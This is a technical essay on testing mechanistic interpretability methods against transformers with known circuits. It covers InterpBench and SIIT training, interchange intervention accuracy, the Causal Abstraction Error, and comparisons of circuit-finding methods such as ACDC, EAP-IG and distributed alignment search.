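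The effects inside the circuits are less uniform. In the model that extracts the unique tokens from a string, the median component changed the output in only 14% of swaps. In a model that simply returns its input, one component of the official circuit had no effect. A method that left this component out would score lower, even though it would be right about the network.

In other tests, replacing a single component outside the circuit with its average output had almost no effect, but replacing it with zero sometimes had a large one. In the model for `pair_balance`, the bracket-counting program, zeroing the median outside component changed the output 75% of the time. The constant node in the 3x + 2 example would behave the same way, because its average is 7, so averaging changes nothing, but setting it to zero lowers every answer by 7. Gupta and colleagues consider zeroing unreliable because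 it can put a network into states it never normally enters, though they concede the result may mean the circuits "are not entirely true".

Replacing all the outside components with their averages at once reduced the `frac_prevs` model's accuracy to zero and the `pair_balance` model's to 52.5%. The 14 models that choose between categories kept accuracies between 63.2% and 100%. The drops are harder to explain away, because the replacement should have made little difference if the outside components wrote much the same thing on every input.

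Gupta and colleagues point out that such a large intervention can disturb any network and that for numerical tasks they count an error of 0.05 as wrong. If they allow errors of up to 0.25, the `frac_prevs` model gets 84.1% right, but that allowance is generous because its answers only range from 0 to 1. A circuit is supposed to be enough to produce the behaviour on its own, and under this test several of the official circuits are not. SIIT establishes only that swapping components outside the circuit between ordinary inputs rarely changes the answer.

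### How natural are they?

To judge how realistic the compiled, IIT and SIIT models were, Gupta and colleagues compared them with transformers of the same size that they had trained normally on the same tasks. First, they measured the divergence between the weight distributions of the `frac_prevs` models, which is 0 if the distributions are identical. Second, they ran ACDC, the automatic circuit-finding method, with a range of thresholds, and recorded the accuracy after knocking out the components that ACDC rejected at each threshold. They then calculated how closely these accuracies tracked those of the normally trained models, averaged over five tasks.

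| Type of model | Divergence from normal weights | Correlation with normal accuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Tracr | 6.87 | 0.57 |
| IIT | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| SIIT | 0.16 | 0.80 |

SIIT models are clearly closer to normal models than compiled ones are. IIT models are slightly closer still, although Gupta and colleagues think the gap is too small to support a conclusion. The first measure is weak because it only counts how many weights there are of each size. Shuffling all the weights in a matrix would wreck the computation but leave the distribution unchanged.

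SIIT trains for a sharp boundary between the circuit and the rest of the model, which GPT-2 small lacks. Swapping the median circuit component changes the output 99% of the time in InterpBench's IOI model, but only 1.4% of the time in the published IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. Some components outside that published circuit also have larger effects than some inside it. Tan and colleagues also note that the InterpBench program models, like the compiled models they come from, have no layer normalisation.

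Gupta and colleagues found that the SIIT models had very small gradients, possibly because training had continued until both accuracies were perfect. Some circuit-finding methods estimate a component's importance from gradients instead of swapping it, so the small gradients may make these methods do badly on InterpBench for a reason that has little to do with circuits. SIIT has made the weights look more natural, but the models still lack superposition, one of the main things that makes trained networks hard to read, because each model performs only one task and has too few features to need it.

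### Many programs fail to train

InterpBench contains only models for which SIIT worked, so we can learn little from it about how often SIIT works. Tan and colleagues tried SIIT on 30 further programs from *TracrBench*. They reloaded each trained model and checked whether it reproduced its program's behaviour on new inputs. Eight passed, 21 failed, and one program didn't compile within the time limit.

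More tuning might fix some of the failures. In short training runs on seven programs, Gupta and colleagues found that the results for some programs varied a lot with the random initialisation and the weight given to the strictness loss, while the results for others hardly varied. But a failure rate of 70% suggests that the successes are a biased sample, favouring algorithms that gradient descent can easily learn in Tracr's layout. Methods may therefore be tested on easier circuits than the full range of programs would provide.

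Passing the accuracy tests doesn't guarantee a good model either. Anders and Garriga-Alonso reviewed the InterpBench models that were public in 2024 and concluded that some didn't work as intended and others had memorised their answers. They considered five the most robust, including the ones for `frac_prevs` and `pair_balance`.

How much evidence a perfect score provides also depends on the inputs. If the task is to decide whether a string of brackets is balanced, a network can be right about 99% of the time on random strings by always answering no, because almost none of them are balanced. Swaps between such strings rarely change the correct answer, so they hardly test the circuit. When Anders and Garriga-Alonso trained a model on this task, they built a dataset with many balanced and nearly balanced strings to avoid this problem.

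### Several circuits in one MLP

That model was part of an attempt to make the benchmark harder to read. In trained language models, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. Anders and Garriga-Alonso hoped to reproduce it by training several known circuits into one transformer and making them share an MLP. They used four tasks:

- deciding whether brackets are balanced
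- deciding whether there are more opening than closing brackets
- removing consecutive duplicates
- keeping only the first occurrence of each token

Anders and Garriga-Alonso first trained a separate model for each task to check that its circuit could be learned. In the combined models, an extra token at the start of the input identifies the task, and a spare attention head reads it. The circuits overlap in the MLPs but not in the attention heads. Swaps between tasks could present a bracket task with letters, so the researchers replaced any token that didn't belong to the task with a random one that did.

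The models trained, but it is unknown whether any neuron took on several roles. Anders and Garriga-Alonso deliberately left the network free to keep the tasks in separate neurons, and ran out of time before checking whether it had. They had also planned to try sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into features. They anticipated that if an autoencoder failed to find the expected features, the autoencoder might be at fault or SIIT might not have produced the intended computation, but a compiled model wouldn't leave this doubt.

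They also asked whether similar training could sharpen a circuit in an existing language model. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) tries something close to this by training GPT-2 further to make its IOI circuit more concentrated. In 64.5% of cases, swapping the outputs of the S-inhibition heads in the unmodified model gives the answer that the published algorithm predicts. The extra training raises this to 93.0%. For the name mover heads, the figure is 99.5% both before and after. The original GPT-2 therefore matched the algorithm well in its last step but much less well in the step before. Even after the extra training, the algorithm gets about 7% of S-inhibition swaps wrong, which is a higher error rate than InterpBench allowed for its main models.

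## How is a proposed grouping scored against the known algorithm?

When researchers know the algorithm, they can separately check whether a proposed coarse-graining groups the right parts, whether each group carries the value its label describes, and whether the high-level model predicts the effects of interventions. A grouping can pass one check and fail another. In the IOI circuit, grouping the duplicate token heads with the induction heads was sensible, but the label "which name is repeated" was wrong.

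### Are the right parts together?

The simplest score is computed over pairs of components and ignores labels. Suppose six components form three true groups, {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6}, and a method returns {1, 2, 3}, {4} and {5, 6}. The method groups four pairs (1–2, 1–3, 2–3 and 5–6), and two of them are correct, so its precision is 2/4. The true groups contain three pairs, and the method found two of them, so its recall is 2/3.

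Scoring a grouping requires both precision and recall. Putting all six components into one group finds every true pair but has a precision of only 3/15, while leaving every component on its own makes no false pairs but has a recall of zero.

In a small circuit, a grouping can also get pairs right by chance. Randomly assigning the six components to groups of three, one and two would still give 0.8 correct pairs on average. The adjusted Rand index, a standard score for comparing groupings, corrects for this. It is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random grouping. The grouping above scores 0.44.

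Counting pairs gives large groups more weight, because a group of ten contains 45 pairs and a group of two contains only one. If a network has two true pairs and a dummy class of twelve idle components, the idle ones form 66 pairs, so a method could score well just by grouping them together. It's better to score the dummy class separately, as a test of whether the method found the right components at all. InterpBench's small circuits have the opposite problem, because two components form a single pair, which a method either finds or doesn't.

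### Does each group carry the right value?

In a compiled model, researchers can read a variable from its labelled dimensions and compare it with the proposal. In an SIIT model, they know the variable's value but not how the component encodes it, so they may train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the variable from the group's activations.

A successful probe is weak evidence that the network uses the information the probe finds. In the `frac_prevs` model, a probe on the residual stream could predict `is_x` perfectly before MLP 1 has computed it, because the input dimension for the token x already contains the same information. Geiger and colleagues point out in their work on IIT that the information a probe finds may play no causal role in the network's behaviour. Researchers have to intervene on the network to find out whether it does.

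### Interchange intervention accuracy

Suppose a method proposes that a group of components in the sorting model carries `target_pos`, each token's position in the sorted list. The base input is 3, 1, 2 and the source input is 2, 3, 1, whose target positions are 1, 2, 0. If we give the high-level model the base input with the source's target positions, it puts the 3 at position 1, the 1 at position 2 and the 2 at position 0, so it returns 2, 3, 1. This happens to match the source input.

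We then run the network on the base, but replace the group's activations with those from the source. If the group carries the variable, the network also returns 2, 3, 1. If it doesn't, for instance because it contains only the idle second MLP, the network still returns 1, 2, 3.

IIA is the share of such swaps on which the two outputs agree. The numbers 1, 2 and 3 can come in six orders, so there are 36 pairs of base and source. The right group gets all 36 correct, while the idle MLP gets only the six in which the base and source are the same list. In those six, the swap has no effect and IIA is the same as ordinary accuracy, as Geiger and colleagues note in *Causal Abstraction*.

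So a group that does nothing scores 17% here. With lists of two numbers it would score 50%, and in tasks where most inputs have the same answer it can come close to 100%. An IIA figure therefore means little without this baseline. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) removes this unearned credit by counting only interventions that change the output label. It also shows how long it can take to search for variables whose location is unknown. It tested 14 variables in each of 11 layers of BERT, and the 154 experiments took an average of 1.15 hours each.

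Testing a high-level model with several variables requires swapping more than one at a time. Suppose a network stores three copies of a yes-or-no answer and outputs the majority. Swapping any one copy never changes the output, so an explanation that calls all three copies irrelevant would pass every test that swaps only one. Swapping in two copies from an input with the opposite answer would change the output and show that the explanation is wrong. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) defines IIA using a separate source input for each variable and swaps all the variables at once. With six inputs, the number of combinations grows from 36 for one variable to 1,296 for three.

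For networks that output probabilities, IIA depends only on the final answer, so it doesn't change if a swap lowers the probability of the right answer from 99% to 51%. Gupta and colleagues therefore also measured how far each swap moved the whole output distribution away from the base's correct answer. Their scale is 0 if the swap has no effect and 1 if it has as much effect as running the network on the source.

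### What an average can hide

An intermediate IIA is hard to interpret because it doesn't show where the explanation fails. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, illustrate this with a version of GPT-2 small that they trained to compute a logical formula:

(A and B) or C

Researchers searched the network for a location that carried the final answer. One location in layer 7, well before the output, had an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of about 78%, so it might appear to hold a noisy copy of the answer.

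Two inputs were linked if swaps in both directions gave the predicted result. A search for large sets in which nearly all pairs were linked then divided the inputs into those where "A and B" was false, so the answer was C, and those where "A and B" was true. Swaps within either set usually worked, but swaps between the sets often failed.

This pattern suggests that the place carries C and not the full answer. If A, B and C are each true half the time, a place that carried only C would have an expected IIA of 81%, close to the measured figure. The high-level model needs "A and B" as a separate variable, and Li and colleagues found places in the network that matched it. Because the failures were systematic, they could be used to improve the explanation in a way that the average could not.

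### Testing the scores themselves

Méloux and colleagues tested more than thirty scores on ten simulated systems with known explanations, including a gas of 128 particles, a population of predators and prey, a gene network, a processor and a Tracr transformer that ranks three tokens by size. For each system, they compared a valid explanation with deliberately broken cases. In one broken case for the Tracr model, the explanation ranks the tokens in reverse order. In another, they added noise to the residual stream, so the network no longer follows the explanation reliably. They wanted a score of at most 0.10 for a valid explanation and at least 0.15 for a broken one.

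Scores based on causal abstraction, including interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), were the best at distinguishing valid explanations from broken ones. The alternatives compared outputs, measured how sensitive the outputs were to each input, or measured what information the system contained. Some applied to only a few systems, and others gave low scores to valid explanations.

These results are weaker evidence about grouping than one might expect. The explanation of the Tracr model covers only its input tokens and output ranks, so no attention head or MLP belongs to any group. Across all ten systems, only one broken case, in the gene network, assigns the wrong parts to a variable. The other broken cases change the high-level model or the system itself.

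Méloux and colleagues also built six small examples of faulty explanations by hand. Each explanation either fits the system's ordinary behaviour or fails only under particular interventions.

| Failure | What the system does | What the explanation gets wrong | Does IIA detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hidden influence | a resource level r multiplies the final prey population by 1 + γr | leaves out r as irrelevant | no |
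| 2. Backup path | y = m or (a xor b) | leaves out a and b as irrelevant | no |
| 3. Wrong intermediate value | m = 2x, z = m + 3 | m = 3x, z = ⅔m + 3 | no |
| 4. Spurious step | m = 2x + 1 and, separately, y = 3x + 2 | computes y from m | yes |
| 5. Unreachable values | m is only ever 0 or 2, and y is true if m is at least 2 | makes y true if m is at least 1 | yes |
| 6. Missing step | m = 2x + 1, y = 1.5m + 0.5 | computes y directly from x | no |

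(The expression "a xor b" is true if exactly one of a and b is true.)

IIA misses the first two failures because it only swaps parts that belong to a variable. It never touches r, a or b.

It misses the third because it only compares outputs. If the source has x = 4, the system's m is 8 and the explanation's m is 12. Each model receives its own value, and both return 11. Setting m to 12 in both would reveal the difference, because the system would then return 15 and the explanation would still return 11.

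This third failure is an error only under some value maps. If the map may multiply the system's m by 1.5, the explanation is correct. Méloux and colleagues treat it as broken because they require the two values of m to be equal. The sorting model has a similar ambiguity, since both the reciprocal and the count get a perfect IIA score as `target_pos`. IIA can show that a group carries the right information, but it doesn't test how the group's activations translate into values.

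The results for the last two failures are puzzling. Failures 4 and 6 are mirror images, and IIA as defined should detect both. In failure 6, swapping m changes the system's output but not the explanation's. In failure 5, the system and the explanation disagree only when m is 1. No ordinary input produces that value, so copying values between ordinary runs shouldn't reveal the problem. Méloux and colleagues explain neither result. Their version of IIA may differ from the definition, so I would put more weight on the first three failures, where the reasons are clear.

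### The Causal Abstraction Error

Méloux and colleagues designed a new score, the Causal Abstraction Error (CAE), to detect all six failures. It starts from the equation that defines causal abstraction and measures how far apart the two sides are. In the same simplified notation as before:

CAE = average over interventions i of distance( τ(run(L, i)), run(H, ω(i)) )

A CAE of zero means that the network matched the high-level model on every intervention in the sample. Because the score uses a distance, a small mismatch raises it less than a large one.

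The CAE differs from IIA in the interventions it uses and the variables it compares. It can set variables to values that no ordinary input produces, and it often sets several at once. It can compare intermediate variables as well as outputs, which requires an explicit value map. The top-down version chooses interventions by picking values for the high-level variables, then picking a random network state that translates into them. The bottom-up version picks a network state and translates it into values for the high-level variables.

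Unusual values can expose errors like failure 5, but a high score on them could reflect an intervention that the program was never meant to handle. For example, setting all three target positions in the sorting model to 0 would require one attention head to copy three tokens at once, which Tracr's categorical encoding doesn't allow.

The most important addition is a test of the parts that the explanation leaves out. On some samples, the CAE overwrites these parts with noise. The high-level model predicts no change, so any change in the output adds to the error. In failure 2, suppose m, a and b are all false, so the output is false, as the explanation predicts. If the noise makes a true and leaves b false, the output becomes true and the explanation is wrong. If the noise makes both true, the output stays false, so a single sample may miss the error.

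SIIT's strictness loss uses the same idea, but it replaces the outside components with their values from other inputs. Noise can detect more, because it can reveal a backup path that is inactive on every ordinary input. But it can also push a network into states it never normally enters, and the test may then penalize a valid explanation. Something like this happened in failure 5, where noise raised the valid explanation's score and made the broken one harder to distinguish.

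In the six small failures, only the CAE with this test detected every problem. Without the test, the CAE missed failures 1 and 2. For failure 1, the score was near zero without the test and near one with it. The ten larger systems add little evidence, because most of them have no parts for the test to disturb. Méloux and colleagues label many parts, such as the wires inside an adder, "internal" and exempt them. Some exemptions are reasonable, because a wire that relays a variable will affect the output. But anyone who applies the test to a transformer will have to justify each exemption, because an inconvenient component could be exempted in the same way.

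The comparison method also made failures easier to detect than they would be in practice. For each failure, Méloux and colleagues computed 100 scores for the valid explanation and 100 for the broken one, then tested whether the two sets differed. A researcher studying a language model has only the proposed explanation and no valid one to compare it with.

A researcher can coarse-grain a network in two stages, first simplifying it into a graph of components and then simplifying the graph into a short algorithm. Méloux and colleagues prove that, for one common distance measure and compatible choices of interventions, the CAE of the whole simplification is at most the sum of the CAEs of the two stages. If the stages have errors of 0.02 and 0.03, the total error is at most 0.05.

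### How many interventions does it take?

For most of the systems, about 30 interventions were enough to distinguish valid from broken explanations nearly every time. But the number needed depends on how often the broken explanation makes a wrong prediction.

Méloux and colleagues measured this with Tracr programs that rank the tokens in a list. They compiled programs for nine list lengths between 2 and 15 and paired each one with an explanation that is wrong only when the first token is the smallest. In that case, the explanation gives the first token the highest rank instead of rank 0. For the list 1, 3, 2, the correct ranks are 0, 2, 1, but the explanation predicts 2, 2, 1. In a random list of ℓ different tokens, the first is the smallest with probability 1/ℓ, so the error is rarer in longer lists.

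The number of interventions needed grew in proportion to the length, as expected. More generally, if an error appears in a fraction p of cases, detecting it takes on the order of 1/p interventions. For a given p, this number doesn't depend on the network's size or depth, although each intervention takes more computing on a larger network.

The exact multiple is less certain. Méloux and colleagues write that an analytic calculation gives about 2.5ℓ interventions for a 95% chance of detection. Their appendix contains the measured detection curves and the minimum numbers of interventions, but no derivation of 2.5. A simple calculation gives a somewhat different answer. The chance of missing the error n times in a row is (1 − 1/ℓ)ⁿ, and setting this to 5% gives

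n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1/ℓ)

This is about 2.2ℓ for lists of length 2 and 2.9ℓ for length 15, and it approaches 3ℓ as lists get longer. The figure of 2.5ℓ is a fair average for short lists. For length 15 it would give a detection chance of about 92%, so the discrepancy is small.

By the same arithmetic, 30 interventions have about a 96% chance of detecting an error that affects one case in ten, but only a 26% chance if it affects one case in a hundred. The arithmetic also applies to IIA: if a group passes 1,000 randomly chosen swaps without a mistake, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.3% at the 95% confidence level.

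Random sampling is an inefficient way to find an error that someone already suspects. A researcher who doubted the explanation's treatment of the first token could put the smallest number there and find the mistake in one attempt. Méloux and colleagues suggest that future work should choose interventions adaptively, which would find rare errors in fewer attempts when there is some clue about where to look.

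### When the alignment map does the computing

An explanation can pass all these intervention tests because its alignment map performs a computation that the network does not. Suppose a network copies three numbers, x₁, x₂ and x₃, forward and adds all three at once in its last layer. Someone proposes that it first computes a subtotal, x₁ + x₂, and then adds x₃. They assign the copies of x₁ and x₂ to the variable "subtotal" and use a value map that adds them.

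This explanation is wrong because the network never computes a subtotal, but no interchange intervention will reveal the error. With a base of 1, 2, 3 and a source of 4, 5, 6, replacing the base's two copies with the source's makes the network return 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. The high-level model adds the source's subtotal, 9, to the base's 3 and also returns 12. The outputs will match for every other base and source too. The CAE would also be zero, because the subtotal that the value map computes always matches the one in the high-level model.

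Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the CAE cannot rule out an alignment map made complex enough to pass. They mention three safeguards: each part of the network belongs to at most one variable, the parts left out are tested with noise, and interventions can target several variables at once. The subtotal explanation satisfies all three. Its value map only has to add two numbers, and proofs show that sufficiently flexible maps make the test trivial.

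In a compiled model, researchers can see the problem by checking the answer key, which lists what every component writes, because no component writes a subtotal. An ordinary language model has no such list, so researchers have to restrict the value maps before they begin, for example by requiring that a variable's value can be read from a single direction in the residual stream. The CAE measures how well an explanation predicts the results of interventions under a chosen map, but it can't determine which maps to allow.

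## Do circuit-finding methods pick out the right components?

A grouping starts from a circuit, so mistakes in the circuit can cause mistakes in the grouping. If a circuit-finding method misses a component that carries a variable, the group for that variable will be incomplete, and swapping the group's values may have too little effect on the output. If the method includes an idle component, the researcher has to fit it into a group or invent a variable for it. In compiled and SIIT models, researchers can count both kinds of mistake.

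### How the methods choose connections

ACDC works backwards from the output. At each component, it takes the incoming connections one at a time and replaces what passes along them with the value from a source input. Let D(H) be the average divergence between the full model's output and the output of the current circuit, H. ACDC permanently removes a connection e if

D(H without e) − D(H) < τ

The user sets the threshold τ, and a higher threshold usually gives a smaller circuit. Each test depends on the earlier removals, so ACDC has to run the tests in sequence, which is slow in a model like GPT-2 small that has about 32,000 connections.

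Subnetwork probing learns the circuit by gradient descent. Every component gets a number between 0 and 1 that sets the mix of its normal output and its output on a source input. Training adjusts these numbers to keep the model's behaviour the same while switching off as many components as possible. Each number is then rounded to 0 or 1. This is the node version, and an edge version does the same for individual connections.

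Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effect of every connection at once. If a connection carries the vector m on the base input and m′ on the source, the estimated effect of replacing one with the other is

(m′ − m) · ∇L(m)

where L is the measure of performance. The estimate assumes that L changes at a constant rate between m and m′. Suppose instead that L equals m up to 1 and then stays flat, and that m is 3 and m′ is 0. Replacing m lowers L by 1, but the slope at 3 is zero, so EAP gives the connection a score of zero. The integrated-gradients form, EAP-IG, averages the slope over several points between the two values. At 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 the slopes are 1, 0 and 0, so the estimate is (0 − 3) × ⅓ = −1, which is correct.

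Backups cause problems for any method that judges connections one at a time. Suppose a component returns "true" if either of two copies of a variable is true. Replacing one copy doesn't change the output, so ACDC removes the first copy it tests. The second copy is then essential, so ACDC keeps it. The resulting circuit reproduces the behaviour but contains only one of the two copies, and which one depends on the order of testing. Conmy and colleagues found in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* that this order affected their results in one case.

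### An early test on two compiled programs

In 2023, Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two Tracr models, one for `frac_prevs` and one that reverses a list, whose circuits had 10 and 15 connections. When ACDC replaced activations with values from source inputs, it did poorly on both models, although it beat subnetwork probing and a method that ranks components by importance on the reversing program. When it replaced activations with zeros, it recovered both circuits perfectly, even at the smallest thresholds.

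Position information probably explains much of the difference. The working head in `frac_prevs` needs each token's position to determine which tokens came earlier. But the positions are the same on every input, so swapping them between inputs has no effect, and ACDC removes the connection that carries them. Setting them to zero does disrupt the head, so ACDC then keeps the connection. The reversing program relies on positions too.

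Both results are defensible, because the head reads the positions, but the positions don't explain why the output differs between inputs. An answer key for connections therefore has to specify the intervention it is based on, just as an answer key for variables has to specify a level of detail.

Zeroing also suits compiled models unusually well because their idle components already write zero. Zeroing those components changes nothing, so any positive threshold will remove them. But in some SIIT models, zeroing unused components had large effects. The perfect recovery is therefore due in large part to the compiler. Gupta and colleagues later ran ACDC on Tracr and SIIT versions of the same programs, and in all but five cases it recovered the Tracr version's connections at least as well as the SIIT version's.

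### Five methods on InterpBench

Gupta and colleagues compared the methods on the 16 main InterpBench models using edge AUROC, the chance that a method scores a randomly chosen true connection above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because ACDC and subnetwork probing return a circuit rather than a ranking, the researchers varied ACDC's threshold and subnetwork probing's penalty for keeping components, then calculated the score from the resulting circuits.

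The table compares ACDC with the other four methods. The effect size is the chance that a randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen score from the other method, so 0.5 means no difference.

| Compared with ACDC | Effect size | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Node subnetwork probing | 0.742 | 0.0004 |
| Edge subnetwork probing | 0.541 | 0.028 |
| EAP | 0.910 | 0.00006 |
| EAP-IG | 0.555 | 0.099 |

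ACDC clearly beat node subnetwork probing, which the 2023 comparison could not establish with only five tasks. But part of the lead comes from how Gupta and colleagues scored the methods. Node subnetwork probing selects components, and they counted every connection between two selected components as part of its circuit. If the true circuit is a chain from A to B to C, a method that selects exactly those three components is still scored as wrongly including a connection from A to C.

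The result for edge subnetwork probing looks odd, because an effect size so close to 0.5 shouldn't be significant with only 16 models. Gupta and colleagues say they used the Mann–Whitney test, which treats the two sets of scores as unrelated and would give a p-value of about 0.7 here. But several of the printed values are exactly what a paired test on 16 models would give. A paired test compares two methods model by model, so it is the better choice when both have run on the same models. If they used one, ACDC's advantage over edge subnetwork probing was fairly consistent but small.

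EAP-IG did not differ significantly from ACDC. Gupta and colleagues conclude that it is as good as ACDC on these tasks, but the test can't establish that, because with 16 models it could easily miss a modest difference. On the model that checks whether a token's length is odd or even, every method except plain EAP beat ACDC, and nobody has explained why.

Plain EAP did much worse than the other methods. Gupta and colleagues suspect that the very small gradients of SIIT models are the cause, but small gradients alone can't explain the result, because edge AUROC depends only on how the edges are ranked, and dividing every EAP score by the same number would leave the ranking unchanged. The gradients must also be a poor guide to which connections matter. A flat spot at the base input, as in the example above, would make them so, and would also explain why averaging over several points helps so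 much.

### Learning from circuits that are already known

All of these methods start afresh on each model. Tan and colleagues instead trained a graph neural network on models with known circuits and applied it to models it had not seen, an approach they call Graph Circuit Learning. They wanted a method that could take account of how connections interact, which they define as

interaction(e₁, e₂) = effect(e₁ and e₂) − effect(e₁) − effect(e₂)

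In the backup example, replacing either copy alone has no effect, so each connection looks unimportant by itself, but replacing both changes the answer. The interaction therefore accounts for the whole effect.

For each connection, the network receives vectors containing the activations of the component the connection comes from and the messages it carries, on both the base and the source input. Other vectors contain gradients that show how changes at the connection's other end would affect the task. Over rounds of message passing, the network updates its description of each connection using the connections that lead into it or follow from it. It then combines the results over token positions and input pairs to give every connection one score. During training, Tan and colleagues compared these scores with the true circuits.

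The network was trained on 25 models and tested on 16 others, 15 of them from InterpBench. Models that shared a program or a circuit stayed on the same side of the split, so the network could not do well just by recognising a circuit from training. This left only seven groups of related models to learn from.

With message passing, the network's median edge AUROC on the held-out models was 0.946, compared with 0.926 without it. The difference is only slightly larger than the standard deviation between training runs, which was about 0.014. Message passing had a clearer advantage on other measures. When the circuits could be no larger than the true ones, the network found a median of 46% of the true connections with message passing and 30% without it.

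Tan and colleagues also adapted PGExplainer, a method for explaining the predictions of graph neural networks. Their version trains a small network to score connections using the transformer's weights. It replaces the values on low-scoring connections with values from a source input, and adjusts the scores until this no longer changes the transformer's output. It must be retrained for each model but doesn't need any known circuits, and it reached a median of 0.950. So using known circuits gave no advantage on this measure.

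These figures come from circuits of ten fixed sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the connections. The measurement is coarse because in a model with 110 connections, a common size in this benchmark, the three smallest circuits contain no connections. EAP-IG had the highest median on this measurement. When Tan and colleagues instead used every available threshold, ACDC scored highest at 0.979, followed by EAP-IG at 0.975 and plain EAP at 0.960. Graph Circuit Learning, with settings chosen again for this second measurement, scored 0.945, or 0.858 without message passing. The PGExplainer adaptation scored lower than Graph Circuit Learning.

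Plain EAP's good result is surprising because it did poorly in 2024. The two studies used different sets of models, and EAP's mean in the rerun was only 0.896, so it must have done much worse on some models than others. Its results seem to depend a good deal on which models are tested.

### A good ranking can still give a bad circuit

In the median held-out model, only about 6% of connections belonged to the circuit, so a method with an edge AUROC of 0.95 can still rank several false connections above a true one. Suppose six of a model's 110 connections are true. At that AUROC, a true connection has on average 5% of the 104 false ones, or about five, ranked above it. A researcher who takes the top six could easily get a circuit in which half the connections are false.

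The rerun shows the same problem. In this table, precision and recall are calculated over connections instead of pairs of components, for circuits no larger than the true one. The last column is a score from *MIB* that measures how much the behaviour of a method's circuits differs from the full model's across the ten sizes (0 is best). This score is a mean over the 16 models, and the other columns are medians.

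| Method | Edge AUROC, all thresholds | Precision | Recall | Distance from full model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.043 |
| EAP-IG | 0.975 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.054 |
| EAP | 0.960 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.168 |
| Edge subnetwork probing | 0.855 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.047 |
| Node subnetwork probing | 0.848 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.138 |

Even the best methods miss about 40% of the true connections at this circuit size. A larger circuit would include more of them, but also more false ones. Researchers can use the true connections to choose a cutoff when they know them, but have to choose it some other way for an ordinary model.

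Researchers usually test a circuit by checking whether it behaves like the full model, but the last column shows that this can be a poor guide to whether the circuit has the right components. Edge subnetwork probing preserves behaviour almost as well as ACDC, yet it ranks the connections much less accurately than plain EAP, whose circuits preserve behaviour worst of the five. Subnetwork probing trains directly for matching behaviour, so it may find combinations of connections that reproduce the output but aren't the ones in the answer key.

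The scoring also misses some mistakes that matter for grouping. An attention head reads from the residual stream through its queries, keys and values, but InterpBench's answer key only covers the head as a whole. In the sorting program, the last head uses `target_pos` for its keys, which help determine where it attends, and the tokens for its values, which determine what it copies. A method that swapped these two roles would still get a perfect score.

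Edge AUROC doesn't measure grouping. The compiled sorting model has three working components: the head and the MLP that together compute `target_pos`, and the head that moves the tokens. A perfect ranking of the edges would identify every connection between them without showing that the first two belong together. Three components can be divided into groups in five ways, and the ten components of InterpBench's largest circuits in 115,975 ways, but a circuit's edge AUROC is the same however its components are grouped.

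## Do grouping methods recover the true variables?

The direct test of a grouping method is to run it on a model with a known algorithm and compare its groups with the variables the experimenter built in. For most methods, nobody seems to have done this. One reason is that the main benchmark contains very little to group.

Gupta and colleagues matched each attention head of the compiled model to a single head in InterpBench's program model, and each MLP to a single MLP. The correct grouping therefore leaves nearly every component on its own, and a method that never merged anything would look perfect. The exceptions depend on the chosen level of detail, such as whether the head and MLP that compute `target_pos` count as one variable or two.

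The IOI model is the only one in which a variable spans several components, because each step of its algorithm occupies an entire layer of four heads. But a method could find those groups by sorting the heads by layer, without examining what they do. A proper test would spread one variable over several layers and put more than one variable in the same layer. SIIT's loss allows this because the experimenter can assign any set of components to a variable, although the network might not learn the arrangement.

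Most grouping methods work with parts smaller than components, such as neurons, features or directions in the residual stream. Gupta and colleagues point out that a method for finding features should recover the values of the nodes in the true circuit. They left that comparison out because their models lack superposition.

### Learned subspaces

A network can store a variable along a direction that doesn't line up with any single neuron. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* introduced, looks for such directions. The researcher supplies the high-level model, picks a layer and decides how many dimensions each variable gets. DAS then learns a rotation of that layer's activations:

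1. Run the network on a base and a source, and rotate both sets of activations.
2. Copy the coordinates assigned to the variable from the source to the base.
3. Rotate back and let the network finish its computation.
4. Adjust the rotation to bring the output closer to the high-level model's.

The network's weights stay fixed throughout. IIT changes the network to fit an alignment map, whereas DAS changes the map to fit the network.

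A small network with handwritten weights shows why the rotation matters. It computes whether two inputs are both 1, using two hidden units:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂, h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network returns "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. The high-level model has one variable for each input. Suppose the base is (0, 1), the source is (1, 1), and we replace the base's value of x₁ with the source's. The high-level model now has two 1s and returns "true". If we swap h₁ in the network instead, the sum is 0.60 from the source plus 0.94 from the base, which is 1.54, so the network returns "false". The results differ because the weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, so each hidden unit depends on both inputs. If we undo the rotation, the coordinates are x₁ and x₂ again, and swapping the first one gives the right answer.

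The main experiments in the paper used trained networks. In one task, the network takes four objects as input and has to decide whether the first two match each other if and only if the last two do. The obvious algorithm has two variables, one for each comparison. DAS found a subspace for each variable with an IIA of 100%, while a search over groups of neurons reached at most 60%, where chance is about 50%. The 100% is the best of three runs, measured on the same data DAS used to learn the rotation. Nobody built the two variables into the network, so the result can't show whether DAS recovers variables that are known to be there.

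Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on untrained networks, which perform the task at chance. DAS could not raise the IIA in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-dimensional input, because a wide random network offers many directions to search. A high IIA can therefore partly reflect the flexibility of the search rather than what the network learned.

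DAS needs a manual search to find how many dimensions a variable occupies. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaced that search with a learned mask, which gives every coordinate a weight between 0 and 1. This version, Boundless DAS, still needs a researcher to supply the high-level model, so both methods can locate only variables that a researcher has already thought of.

No published study appears to have run DAS on a compiled model and compared the subspace it learned with the dimensions Tracr labelled. The experiment would be easy, and rotating the compiled residual stream first, as Lindner and colleagues suggested, would make it a fairer test.

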